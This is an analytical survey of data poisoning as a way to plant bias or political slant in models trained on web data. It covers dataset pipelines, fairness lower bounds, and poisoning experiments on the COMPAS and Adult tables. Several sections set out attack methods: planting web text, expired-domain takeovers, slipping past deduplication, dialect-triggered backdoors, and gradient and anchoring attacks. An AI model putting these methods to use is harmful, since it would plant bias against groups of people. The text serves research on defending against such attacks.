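# Data poisoning as a source of bias in large models trained on uncurated web data

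## Web data, poisoning and bias: the background

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and the models that generate images from text, learn from text and images scraped from the public web. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants. Almost anyone can publish on the web, so an outsider can try to poison a company's model without breaking into the company's systems. The attacker might want the model to be biased, for example to describe a religious group with contempt, recommend fewer loans for people with certain names, or praise a particular government.

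Poisoning began as a topic in computer security. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Research on bias has its own measures and practices, and much of the difficulty of this subject comes from combining the two fields.

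### From crawl to training set

A web-scale dataset holds millions to billions of items that software has gathered from the web, too many for anyone to check by hand. Many developers release a model without revealing what went into it. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, does reveal this, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in building the institute's family of language models.

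The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, up to the end of 2024. Automatic filters removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, as well as pages that were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, contained stock spam phrases or had no English text. This left 38.8 billion documents, two thirds of which were exact copies. After removing these and near-copies, and cutting out repeated passages, the team had 9.7 billion documents. Classifiers then sorted these into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 bands of quality, and the team drew more heavily on the better bands. The finished mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, which supply 76% of its 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

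No step in this sequence checks whether a page is true, or who wrote it and why. *CORTEX* (2026), which compares how several teams prepared public web corpora, marks factual accuracy as unassessed for both C4 and DCLM. The Olmo team followed DCLM's filtering recipe. Some newer pipelines do screen for harm. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, reports blocking known malicious domains and running a classifier for sensitive content. Such checks are suited to malware sites and obscenity, and are unlikely to flag a calm, well-written article full of falsehoods on a domain with no history.

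Deduplication and quality scoring change which attacks are likely to work. Pasting one article onto a thousand sites gains little, since the Olmo pipeline collapses the copies into one. Among near-copies, however, the pipeline keeps whichever the crawler fetched last, so a doctored version of a genuine page could in principle replace the original. The quality classifier was trained with chatbot conversations and explanations for laypeople as its examples of good text, and their style is easy to imitate. These are inferences from the published design, and an attacker would still have to guess which pages get through.

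### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives some text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher score. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Olmo 3 trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, and then on a set of long documents.

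Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller dataset, for example one of requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and shifts the model towards the better answer in each pair. The Olmo team then added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its answer passes a check.

Researchers usually express the size of an attack as the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, but the same rate means very different things at different stages of training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that control of 0.1% of the fine-tuning data was enough to inject bias into a language model. That is 100 examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, whereas 0.1% of the web documents in the Olmo mix would be more than three million. However, anyone can put up a web page, while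 an attacker on the fine-tuning data has to reach a smaller and probably better-watched collection. A bias from pretraining must also survive all the later stages to reach users. An experiment on fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about web data, even if the attack succeeds at a low poisoning rate.

Many chatbots also look up web pages when a user asks a question, which is called retrieval. Retrieval can bring false information from a page into an answer without affecting the model's training.

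### What an attacker wants and what an attacker controls

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey whose framework NIST drew on, describes a poisoner by goal, knowledge of the system and capability. The goal is the natural place to start for questions of bias.

Some attackers want to damage a model's overall performance. NIST describes a 2008 attack on spam filters in which the attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. Filters trained on this spam began to block legitimate messages. Such an attacker controls only some of the training examples, and often needs many of them. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives 10% or 20% of the data as typical of earlier work. The developer can also usually detect the damage, because ordinary accuracy scores fall sharply.

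Harm to one group is harder to see. Jagielski and colleagues formalize this case. An attacker adds a small set of poisoned points to a developer's clean data, and the developer unknowingly trains on both. The attacker wants the model to fail on a chosen subpopulation (target damage) and behave normally on everyone else (little collateral damage). The attacker can only add points, and cannot see the exact training set, read the model's parameters or alter what users later submit, much like someone who posts material online and hopes a crawler collects it. Jagielski and colleagues also make the more generous assumption that the attacker has a separate sample of similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. With 126 added points, they raised the error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to 74%, while accuracy on the rest stayed close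 to that of a clean model.

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as any cluster of data points that lie near each other by some measure of distance, such as women over 50 or pictures of white trucks. They cite fairness research showing that classifiers already behave differently for different minority groups, and believe that this disparity makes poisoning attacks on subpopulations easier. This conjecture is reasonable, but an attack on a cluster of photographs shows only that the mechanism exists.

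A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. In the first backdoor attack on modern image classifiers, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, since someone has to insert the trigger. An attacker who wants to cause bias may not need to control the inputs, because the trigger can be a politician's name or a feature of a dialect, which ordinary users supply themselves. A backdoor triggered by a dialect in effect harms the group that speaks it.

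Attackers also use different methods. The crudest is to falsify labels. In a dataset of loan applications, for example, an attacker could mark creditworthy people from one group as defaulters. This requires control over the labels, which an outsider often lacks. Web images are an exception, because the person who posts a picture usually also writes its caption.

Even when someone else labels the data, an attacker can choose what to submit. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer", a phrase quoted in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). *SAGE* (2026) calls such attacks stealthier than label flipping for this reason. However, *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a clean label does not imply a clean sample, because most of these attacks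 alter the example itself, for instance by adding noise to an image that a human would overlook. Only one of the attacks it covers leaves the data wholly unmodified, and it works by changing the order in which the model sees the examples. Someone who wants to introduce bias could also do so by selecting genuine material. For example, a site could republish thousands of genuine crime reports, every one with a suspect of the same nationality. Each report would pass a fact-check, but the collection would still teach a false association. The attacker cannot control the rest of the web, which dilutes the effect.

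Pretraining data for language models has no labels to falsify, so the attacker plants text instead. Poisoned examples in curated datasets had to get past human annotators, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) notes that attacks on uncurated data do not. The attacker chooses the wording, the number of variants and where to publish them, and can get text into a dataset by, for example, buying expired domains that the dataset still links to. The attacker does not control the filters, the final data mix or anything the developer does after pretraining.

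### Measuring social bias and political slant

Social bias is worse treatment or stereotyped portrayal of people based on race, gender, dialect, religion or a similar attribute. Web data contain plenty of it even without an attacker. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention an English–German corpus in which the masculine word for "engineer" was 75 times as common as the feminine one, so a translation program may default to the masculine form.

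The demographic parity gap, a common measure of bias in systems that make decisions, is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive the favourable outcome. Suppose a classifier approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If an attacker then poisons the training data, and the retrained classifier still approves 60 applicants from group A but only 30 from group B, the gap doubles to 30 percentage points.

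The parity gap does not depend on who deserved approval. If the original classifier was right about every applicant despite its 15-point gap, the 15 wrongful refusals caused by the poison cut accuracy in group B from 100% to 85%. If group B made up only 5% of all applicants, overall accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99.25%, a drop few developers would investigate. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate.

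A language model mostly writes text, so somebody has to turn its text into numbers. Yang and colleagues give a general form. Let f be the model, let X_A and X_B be prompts about groups A and B, and let S be a function that scores a response. The model is fair by this measure if the average scores match:

E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))]

If S is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the difference between the two sides is the parity gap again. If S is a classifier of sentiment, or of "regard" (how respectfully a sentence treats its subject), the same equation compares how a model completes sentences about women and about men. Other tests use the model's probabilities. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark, for example, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences. Outsiders generally can't get these probabilities from a commercial chatbot, so they have to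 score its answers instead. The scorer may also be biased. Yang and colleagues cite hate-speech detectors that disproportionately flagged inoffensive posts in African American English. They also stress that their definition of fairness is one of several.

Political slant is a systematic lean for or against a government, party, person or company. Researchers can measure it with the same methods they use for demographic bias, by asking matched questions about two politicians and comparing the sentiment of the answers. However, equal regard is harder to defend as a standard for two governments than for women and men. If one government jails journalists and the other does not, an accurate model may well score them differently. Slant therefore has to be measured against a reference point, such as the answers of a model that was not trained on the planted material. A slanted model may also treat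 every demographic group alike, so evidence that poisoning shifts a model's answers about a president is at best indirect evidence about racial or gender bias.

### New bias, amplified bias and the clean model

In the loan example the poison amplified a bias that was already there. Had the clean classifier approved 60 applicants in each group, the bias would have been new. The figures for the poisoned model could be identical in both cases, and identical again if the attack had achieved nothing:

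| Approvals by the clean model (A / B) | Approvals by the poisoned model (A / B) | Effect of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 45 | 60 / 30 | Doubled an existing gap |
| 60 / 60 | 60 / 30 | Created a new gap |
| 60 / 30 | 60 / 30 | None |

These cases differ only in the left-hand column. An experimenter therefore has to train a comparison model on the same data without the poison and keep everything else equal. One clean model may not be enough, because two training runs can differ by chance. Small differences in score are hard to tell from noise, at least in the small models that Ettinger and colleagues used for development decisions, and they had to design their benchmark suite around this problem.

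Measuring the effect of poisoned pretraining data properly requires training a model twice, once with the poisoned data and once without. The second run takes minutes for a classifier on a laptop, but it is a serious expense for a large model. The Olmo team's main 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, including about 47 days of pretraining, and the team prices the whole run at $2.75 million. This expense largely explains why so much of the evidence comes from small models and from fine-tuning. Outsiders studying a deployed chatbot are in a worse position, because they cannot get a clean version for comparison at any price.

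### The claim under examination

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, examined models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In its security chapter, Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li (2021) warned that training on large and often uncurated web data makes poisoning easier. They gave the example of an attacker who plants hateful speech about a particular person or company on a few pages linked from Reddit. This example fits GPT-2, an early language model whose developers built its training set from pages that Reddit users linked to. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li also called a foundation model a single point of failure, because poisoning it might affect every application built on it, but they noted that a provider who defended the model would protect all of its customers. In the experiments they cited, poisoning made a code assistant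 suggest insecure code and made image models misclassify chosen pictures. Neither result concerned the treatment of social groups, and hate speech about one person or company is closer to slant than to demographic bias.

Yang and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that data poisoning "can introduce new biases into foundation models or exacerbate existing biases". They add that developers must protect a model from poisoning without compromising its fairness, especially when it learns from large, uncurated datasets. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) treats it as settled that poisoning can cause bias, and lists biased models among its results. However, the two goals of poisoning it then defines are a higher overall error rate and wrong predictions for a chosen class.

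The survey offers little support for its claims. It cites two papers for the claim about new and worsened bias. One, by Mehrabi and colleagues, presents attacks on fairness. The other, *Auto-Debias*, appears from its title to be a method for removing bias from language models, and it is hard to see how it supports a claim about attackers. The survey's argument about the drawbacks of defence rests on adversarial training, which hardens a model against manipulated inputs but can reduce performance more for underrepresented groups. Filtering suspected poison out of a training set is a different operation, and whether it has a similar drawback needs separate evidence.

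## What theory proves about fairness when some data are malicious

There are proofs that poisoning can bias simple classifiers. They apply to every training method, including methods designed to be fair, and they quantify how exposed a small group is.

### The malicious noise model

The usual model of the attacker, malicious noise, goes back to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) extends it to data in which each example has features, a group and a correct label. Each example is marked at random with probability α, the poisoning rate, which must be below one half. The adversary may replace the marked examples with anything, including examples with false labels or false group memberships, but cannot change the others. A learner, meaning any procedure that turns a dataset into a classifier,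 then receives the resulting dataset without knowing which examples the adversary replaced.

This adversary knows the clean data, the population they came from and the learner's algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Nobody who puts up web pages knows that much. The random marking is more realistic, since a person who adds pages to the web can't choose which genuine pages they crowd out. An attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures on it can choose, which is closer to a harsher model called nasty noise, in which the adversary picks the examples to corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert's negative results hold there too. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the difference is modest for learners that have to work on any population. If an efficient learner tolerates malicious noise at some rate, another tolerates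 nasty noise at the same rate, with an error higher by roughly that rate. For learners built for one known population, nasty noise can be far harder, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

Malicious noise limits how accurate a learner can be, even when fairness is not a goal. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) states the classic result that a learner that must get its error down to ε on any population can only tolerate a noise rate below ε/(1+ε). An adversary who controls 1% of the data can therefore force an error of about 1%. The adversary can also influence who is harmed by those errors.

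### Why small groups are exposed

Take 100,000 loan records, 5% of them from a minority group, and let α be 1%. The adversary controls about 1,000 records. Among the 99,000 clean ones, 4,950 belong to the group. If the adversary makes all 1,000 look like members, the group appears to have 5,950 members, and about 17% of them are fake. For a group with share r of the population, the fake share is

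α / ((1−α)r + α)

For a group that makes up half the population, the same 1,000 records come to only 2%.

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) proves that this expression also limits how far the adversary can shift a classifier's apparent approval rate for the group. Suppose a classifier approves 40% of the genuine members. Its approval rate in the data falls to 33% if it refuses all the fakes and rises to 50% if it approves them all. A developer who audits the classifier on these data can't tell that the true rate is 40%.

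### Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds

Could a cleverer learner get round this? Konstantinov and Lampert prove that none can in general. Write R for a classifier's error rate and D for its demographic parity gap, both measured on clean data, and let r be the share of the smaller group. Let h be the classifier that the learner picks after seeing the poisoned data, and h* a better one that it could have picked. For any learner there is a population and an adversary such that, with probability at least one half, both of these hold:

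R(h) − R(h*) ≥ min{ α/(1−α), 2r(1−r) }

D(h) − D(h*) ≥ min{ α/(2r(1−r)(1−α)), 1 }

In words, the learner makes about α more errors than it had to, and for a small group its parity gap is wider than necessary by about α/2r. Halving the group's share therefore doubles the extra gap, until the gap is total. The number of examples appears in neither bound, so more data of the same quality won't help. With α at 1%, the formulas give:

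| Smaller group's share | Fakes among its apparent members, at most | Extra parity gap in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2 points |
| 5% | 17% | 11 points |
| 1% | 50% | 51 points |
| 0.5% | 67% | 100 points |

The proof needs only four types of loan applicant, here W, X, Y and Z, and two possible populations that differ in who the rare applicants are. With α at 1% and a 5% minority, they look like this:

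| Type | Share | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 94.5% | majority, repays | majority, repays |
| X | 4.5% | minority, defaults | minority, defaults |
| Y | 0.5% | minority, repays | majority, defaults |
| Z | 0.5% | majority, defaults | minority, repays |

The learner has to choose between Rule 1, which approves W and Y and is right for everyone in population 1, and Rule 2, which approves W and Z and is right for everyone in population 2. If population 1 is the real one, the adversary uses its 1% to add fake records of majority Ys who defaulted and minority Zs who repaid. These match the rare records in population 2 and appear just as often. If population 2 is the real one, the adversary fakes the rare records of population 1 in the same way. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong rule at least half the time.

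Suppose the learner picks rule 2 in population 1. It then approves the whole majority, including defaulters, and refuses the whole minority, including the tenth who would have repaid. The error rate rises by only 1 point. The correct rule was already very unequal, with approval rates of 99.5% and 10%, so the poison widens the gap from 89 points to 100. The theorem also covers new bias, as the same construction with a 0.5% minority shows. There the correct rule approves 99.5% of each group, while the wrong one approves all of the majority and none of the minority and lowers accuracy by just under 1 point.

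In another theorem by Konstantinov and Lampert, the learner returns a classifier with the best possible accuracy, but its parity gap is still wider than necessary by at least min{α/2r, 1}, or 10 points for the 5% group. An accuracy check, which might catch a loss of 1 point, would find no loss here. The theorem requires at least two equally accurate classifiers that treat the groups differently. Such ties can create disparities even without an attacker. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with clean data the expected disparity between subgroups can be 1/4 or more in the worst case, because several classifiers can fit a sample equally well and differ on subgroups. That disparity comes from the randomness of sampling, whereas the gap in Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem persists however large the sample.

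Similar bounds hold for equal opportunity, a fairness rule under which people who deserve approval must have the same chance of it in every group. These bounds depend on the share of the population that is both in the minority and creditworthy. If half of the 5% minority would repay, that share is 2.5%, and the extra gap in the worst case is about 20 points.

All of these bounds are for proper learners, which must return a classifier from a fixed set. If the set includes a classifier that refuses everybody, a learner can always return that one and be perfectly fair but useless, so the theorems can only show that some sets are bad. The example above also depends on rules that ignore the applicant's group. A rule that used the group could approve minority Ys and Zs and refuse majority ones, and would be right in both populations. Some systems can't use such a rule because, for privacy reasons,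 they don't collect group data at the time of use.

Konstantinov and Lampert also construct learners that match their bounds up to constant factors, given enough data, but the constants are large. One of these learners looks for a classifier that does well on both accuracy and parity. For a 5% group, its guarantee limits the parity gap only when α is below about 0.24%, so at α = 1% the gap could be any size.

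### The reply: randomised classifiers

Blum and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to limiting the learner to a fixed set of classifiers. They let the learner follow a classifier most of the time but, with probability p, ignore it and approve the applicant with probability q. Both p and q can differ between groups. They also study a different question, which is how much accuracy on clean data the learner loses when it has to equalise the groups on the poisoned data, the only data it has.

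For demographic parity, the accuracy loss is at most 2α/(1−α), where α is the malicious fraction of the training data. This is about 2 percentage points when α is 1%, and is of the same order as the loss an adversary can force with no fairness rule. If a small group makes up a fraction r of the population, the adversary can distort its approval rate by about α/r. The learner can cancel this distortion by changing decisions only within that group, which amounts to about α of all decisions, however small the group.

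A fairness correction that sacrifices little accuracy can still be unfair. Suppose the earlier classifier, which approves 40% of the 5% minority, also approves 40% of the majority. The adversary plants 1,000 fake minority applicants whom the classifier would approve, raising the minority's apparent approval rate to 50%. The learner in Blum and colleagues' proof brings the rate in the poisoned data back to 40% by randomly refusing a fifth of the minority applicants it would otherwise have approved. Among real applicants, however, the minority's rate falls to 32%. The correction changes only 0.4% of all decisions but creates an 8-point gap between the groups. I think this is the result's main limitation for questions of bias. It shows that attackers can't make demographic parity greatly reduce accuracy, but leaves open how unfair they can make the classifier.

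Konstantinov and Lampert's bounds on the loss of accuracy never exceed α/(1−α), though the parity gap in their theorems can reach a constant. Blum and colleagues describe this earlier paper as proving that proper learners suffer a constant loss of accuracy, which does not shrink with α. The contrast between the two papers is therefore smaller than that description suggests.

The loss is larger under equal opportunity. It can be of order √α, and no learner, randomised or not, can do better in the worst case. If α is 1%, √α is 10%. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data, or about 10,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, and that a perfect classifier exists. The adversary adds 1,000 records of minority applicants who look exactly like defaulters but are labelled "repaid". These records make up 17% of the minority's apparent repayers, and the perfect classifier refuses them all. It therefore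 appears to approve only 83% of creditworthy minority applicants, compared with 100% in the majority.

To undo this, the learner would have to tell the fakes from genuine defaulters with identical features, which Blum and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack. It can instead satisfy the rule by approving every minority applicant, and so lend to the 5% of the population who are minority defaulters. Or it can refuse 17% of the creditworthy majority, which is 7.6% of the population. Mixing the two doesn't help, so it loses at least 5 points of accuracy. More generally, sacrificing accuracy on the minority reduces overall accuracy by about r, and sacrificing it on the majority reduces overall accuracy by about α/r. The worst case is r = √α, where the two losses are equal. Demographic parity is easier to satisfy because it ignores the labels, so the learner can flip any decisions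 in the minority to make the rates match.

Equalised odds, a stricter rule, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. If the minority is no more than α of the population, the adversary can copy every member's record with the opposite label, after which no classifier can distinguish the minority's repayers from its defaulters. To satisfy the rule, the learner must then approve the majority's repayers and defaulters at the same rate too, and it gets half of the majority wrong. Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies in each group. It reduces accuracy by only O(α), because the learner can recalibrate each group separately.

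*Fairis* (2026) raises a related concern about collaborative learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data. If the rule for combining their contributions takes fairness into account, a dishonest participant can exploit it.

### Later results and weaker attackers

Randomisation helps even without a fairness rule. In the example with four types of applicant, a coin toss between the two rules would halve the worst case, to half a point of extra error and about 5 points of extra gap. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves the general result for error, showing that randomised classifiers can reduce it to half of α/(1−α) with a reasonably efficient algorithm. The paper sets no fairness constraint, but it finds a link to multiaccuracy, a fairness property under which a model's average prediction is right for every group on a given list. A learner can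 reach the same optimal error by adjusting a predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated.

Multiaccuracy also matters when poisoned data harm a group they don't belong to. If a learner must approve everyone or refuse everyone, and the labels split almost evenly, a few false labels anywhere in the data can flip the decision for every group. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, show how to adjust a trained model so that the change in a group's average prediction depends only on the corruption inside that group. They also prove that any useful algorithm with this property must be multiaccurate. This protects a group from poisoned data outside it, but much less from fake records labelled as its members. For the 1,000 fakes in a 5% group, their bound still allows the group's average prediction to move by 20 to 40 points, depending on the labels.

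*Adversarial Bias* (2025) proves that an attacker can make naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, maximally unfair. The proof assumes the attacker can add unlimited poisoned data, so it is a weak guide to what a real attacker could do. The measured attacks on fair classifiers are more informative.

Guarantees become possible again when the adversary has less freedom. Konstantinov and Lampert point to earlier methods that recover a fair model when only the labels, or only the group memberships, are corrupt. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly choose an action and learn from the reward. The adversary can falsify only the rewards, and the proposed algorithm keeps its fairness guarantee but loses performance in proportion to the corruption. Using several data sources can also help.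 *FLEA* (2021) offers a provably robust method for fair learning in that setting, and Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that even a small trusted dataset could be valuable. Filtering out the poison first is difficult because, as another theorem shows, a model's loss alone cannot separate poison from genuine minority data.

### From classifiers to generative models

These theorems cover yes-or-no decisions, or something close to them, rather than models that generate text or images. Most assume that each example's group is known, but web pages don't come with group labels, and developers don't choose a language model from a set of candidates under a parity rule. The lower bounds also rest on populations designed to be as difficult as possible, so we can't use them to predict how much bias a given attack would cause in an ordinary dataset.

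Even in web-scale training data, an attacker who writes a tiny share of all documents can write a large share of those about a small group. Suppose that a mix the size of Olmo 3's, which has 3.15 billion web documents, includes 100,000 about a small ethnic group. An attacker who got 20,000 more into the mix would have written a sixth of all the documents about that group while poisoning only about 0.0006% of the mix. Whether this would change how the model writes about the group depends on how it learns from conflicting documents, which only experiments can settle.

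## Experiments on small classifiers

The theorems do not establish how much bias an attacker could cause in an ordinary dataset. Researchers began to measure this in 2020, using attacks designed to make simple classifiers unfair. The data were tables in which each row describes a person. All the studies below use COMPAS, a table that the news organisation ProPublica compiled from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The usual task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.

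### Making unfairness the objective

A conventional poisoner looks for training records that raise a model's error rate. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, gave the attacker a different target, the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb under which this ratio should be at least four fifths. It changes in jumps as individual decisions flip, which makes it awkward to optimise, so Solans and colleagues had the attacker maximise a smoother quantity:

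A = Σ ℓ(disadvantaged person, "approve") + λ Σ ℓ(advantaged person, "refuse")

The sums run over people in a clean sample that the attacker holds. The loss ℓ is large when the model confidently contradicts the label in the brackets, and λ gives the two groups equal weight. In effect, the attacker labels every disadvantaged person "approve" and every advantaged person "refuse", regardless of what they deserve, and then maximizes the model's error on those labels, so a model with a high A refuses disadvantaged people and approves advantaged people.

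The attacker can't edit the model and has to raise A by choosing training records, one at a time:

1. Take a real record at random and flip its label. An unflipped record is a poor start, because the model probably classifies it correctly already, and small changes to it would then have almost no effect.
2. Train the model on the data plus this record.
3. Calculate how A would change if each feature of the record changed slightly and the model were trained again.
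4. Move the features in the direction that raises A, and pull back any value that falls outside the range in the real data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until A stops rising, then start on the next record.

Step 3 requires a differentiable model, meaning one whose parameters change smoothly as the data change. Logistic regression qualifies, but a decision tree doesn't, because it splits people at sharp thresholds. Step 4 keeps each feature within its normal range but doesn't check whether the features can occur together, so the finished record may describe a person who couldn't exist.

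Solans and colleagues first tried this attack on ten artificial datasets of 2,000 records, which differed in how far apart the two groups were at the start. The attack widened the gap in all of them, especially where the groups were already far apart. In these experiments, poisoning could introduce bias but was more effective at worsening existing bias. Much of the damage came from the poisoned models approving more advantaged people who should have been refused. The models also wrongly refused slightly fewer disadvantaged people than before.

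On COMPAS, with 6,167 people and 18 features, the attack again raised disparity by more than it reduced accuracy, and this time it also increased wrongful refusals of disadvantaged people. A conventional attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. Solans and colleagues also tested an attacker who had never seen the model or its training data and prepared the poison on a substitute model trained on similar records. This attack also worked, but above a poisoning rate of about 20% its effects became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. Poison prepared on logistic regression was also effective against support vector machines (which also draw a boundary between two classes) and naive Bayes, but less effective against decision trees and random forests.

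### Contradicting real records

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) describes a cruder method, the anchoring attack, which needs no gradients. The attacker picks an advantaged person with an unfavourable label and adds near-copies of that record with a favourable one. The attacker also picks a disadvantaged person with a favourable label and adds near-copies with an unfavourable one. Training on contradictory labels for similar people shifts the model's decision boundary in favour of the advantaged group and against the disadvantaged one. The attacker can choose the two people at random, or choose those with the largest number of similar neighbours so that each copy affects more people.

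Mehrabi and colleagues compared this with an influence attack, which moves poisoned records step by step much as Solans and colleagues did, but with the objective

(loss of accuracy) + λ · (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is person i's group, z̄ is the average of z, and d(xᵢ) is how far the person falls on the favourable side of the decision boundary. The sum is the covariance between group and decision, so it grows as the model relies more on group membership or on features that stand in for it. Raising λ makes the attack target fairness more and accuracy less.

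The tests used COMPAS, a table of German credit applicants and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. The poisoned data ranged from one record for every ten clean ones to one for every clean one. The influence attack widened the gender gaps in approval rates most, both overall and among deserving people. Anchoring was faster and usually reduced accuracy less. An attack from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed to reduce accuracy, was very effective at that but poor at creating unfairness.

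Two teams have tried to replicate this work, which is the basis for Yang and colleagues' claim about new and worsened bias. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the published code. After partial rewrites and many assumptions, they supported three of the paper's five main claims. They also found that the attack's effectiveness depended on the rule for when to stop it. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a report with the same title, confirmed most of the claims and published a list of corrections. The direction of the effect therefore seems secure, but its size depends on details the original paper left out. Nalmpantis and colleagues also reversed the sign of λ and used the same procedure to remove bias from a dataset.

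### When a fairness rule helps the attacker

These attacks targeted models whose developers had done nothing about fairness. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that models trained to satisfy equalised odds were less resistant to poisoning than models trained without a fairness rule. Equalised odds here means that error rates are equal across groups, both for people who reoffended and for those who did not.

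Their weaker attacker can't invent people or falsify labels, and only selects which genuine records to add. Chang and colleagues gave this attacker 211 records to add to 2,111 clean ones from COMPAS, a poisoning rate of 9%, with race as the protected attribute. They trained logistic regression models with and without the rule and tested them on clean data, averaging over 100 runs:

| Gap that the developer allows in training | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Gap on test data, clean → poisoned |
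|---|---|---|
| Any | 93.7% → 87.6% | 21 → 26 points |
| 10 points | 94.0% → 80.6% | 11 → 29 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% → 73.1% | 6 → 37 points |
| None | 87.4% → 71.6% | 7 → 53 points |

The stricter the rule, the more unfair the poisoned model. An attacker who could also flip labels did only slightly more damage to fairness.

Equalised odds compares rates between groups, and in a subgroup of n people each record changes the rate by 1/n. The clean data contained 152 reoffenders from the smaller racial group and 671 from the larger one, so each record in the smaller subgroup affected the comparison more than four times as much. Chang and colleagues' algorithm found this weakness by itself and put most of the poison in the smaller subgroup.

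Suppose that all 211 poisoned records go into the small subgroup, and that they describe reoffenders who look like people who don't reoffend. A model with no fairness rule can misclassify these records, which make up 9% of its training data, and get everyone else right. The unconstrained models in the experiment did misclassify nearly all of them. Equalised odds rules this out, because the small subgroup, which now appears to have 363 members, would have an error rate of 58% and the larger group would have no errors. To equalise the groups, the model can either misjudge about 390 genuine reoffenders in the larger group, or fit the poisoned records and misjudge the genuine people who resemble them. The test data contain no poison, so either adjustment leaves the groups unequal there.

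The larger group lost more accuracy than the smaller one in the models with a fairness rule, whereas the smaller group lost more in the models without one. An attack through a minority's records doesn't necessarily harm the minority most. (Chang and colleagues call the larger group white and the smaller one Black, apparently by mistake, since Black defendants outnumber white ones in ProPublica's data.)

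The experimental setup makes these numbers look worse than they would be in practice. Logistic regression predicts reoffending with only about 67% accuracy on the full table, so Chang and colleagues first discarded the 40% of people whom a preliminary model found hardest to predict. They then added the discarded records to the pool from which the attacker chose, where they made up four fifths of the total. Much of the poisoned data therefore consisted of real records that had been excluded from the clean data. Adding such records at random widened the gap only to 13 points under the 1-point rule, so the attacker's selection did matter, but a developer with the whole table would not start from a dataset with the hardest cases removed.

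The effects were also weaker on Adult, a census table used to predict who earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. At the same ratio of poison to clean data, the selection attack raised the strictest model's gap from 3 to 19 points and left the unconstrained model almost unchanged. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen records raised the strictest model's gap to 24 points. One problem for the selection attack was that the pool did not contain enough high-earning women to use up the attacker's budget.

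In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) reran the selection attack on COMPAS against a support vector machine corrected to have no gap in training. The gap on test data reached 16 points, whereas Chang and colleagues had reported 25 to 53 points for the versions of their attack that target fairness. The smaller gap is further reason for caution, although the two teams used different classifiers, which may explain part of the difference.

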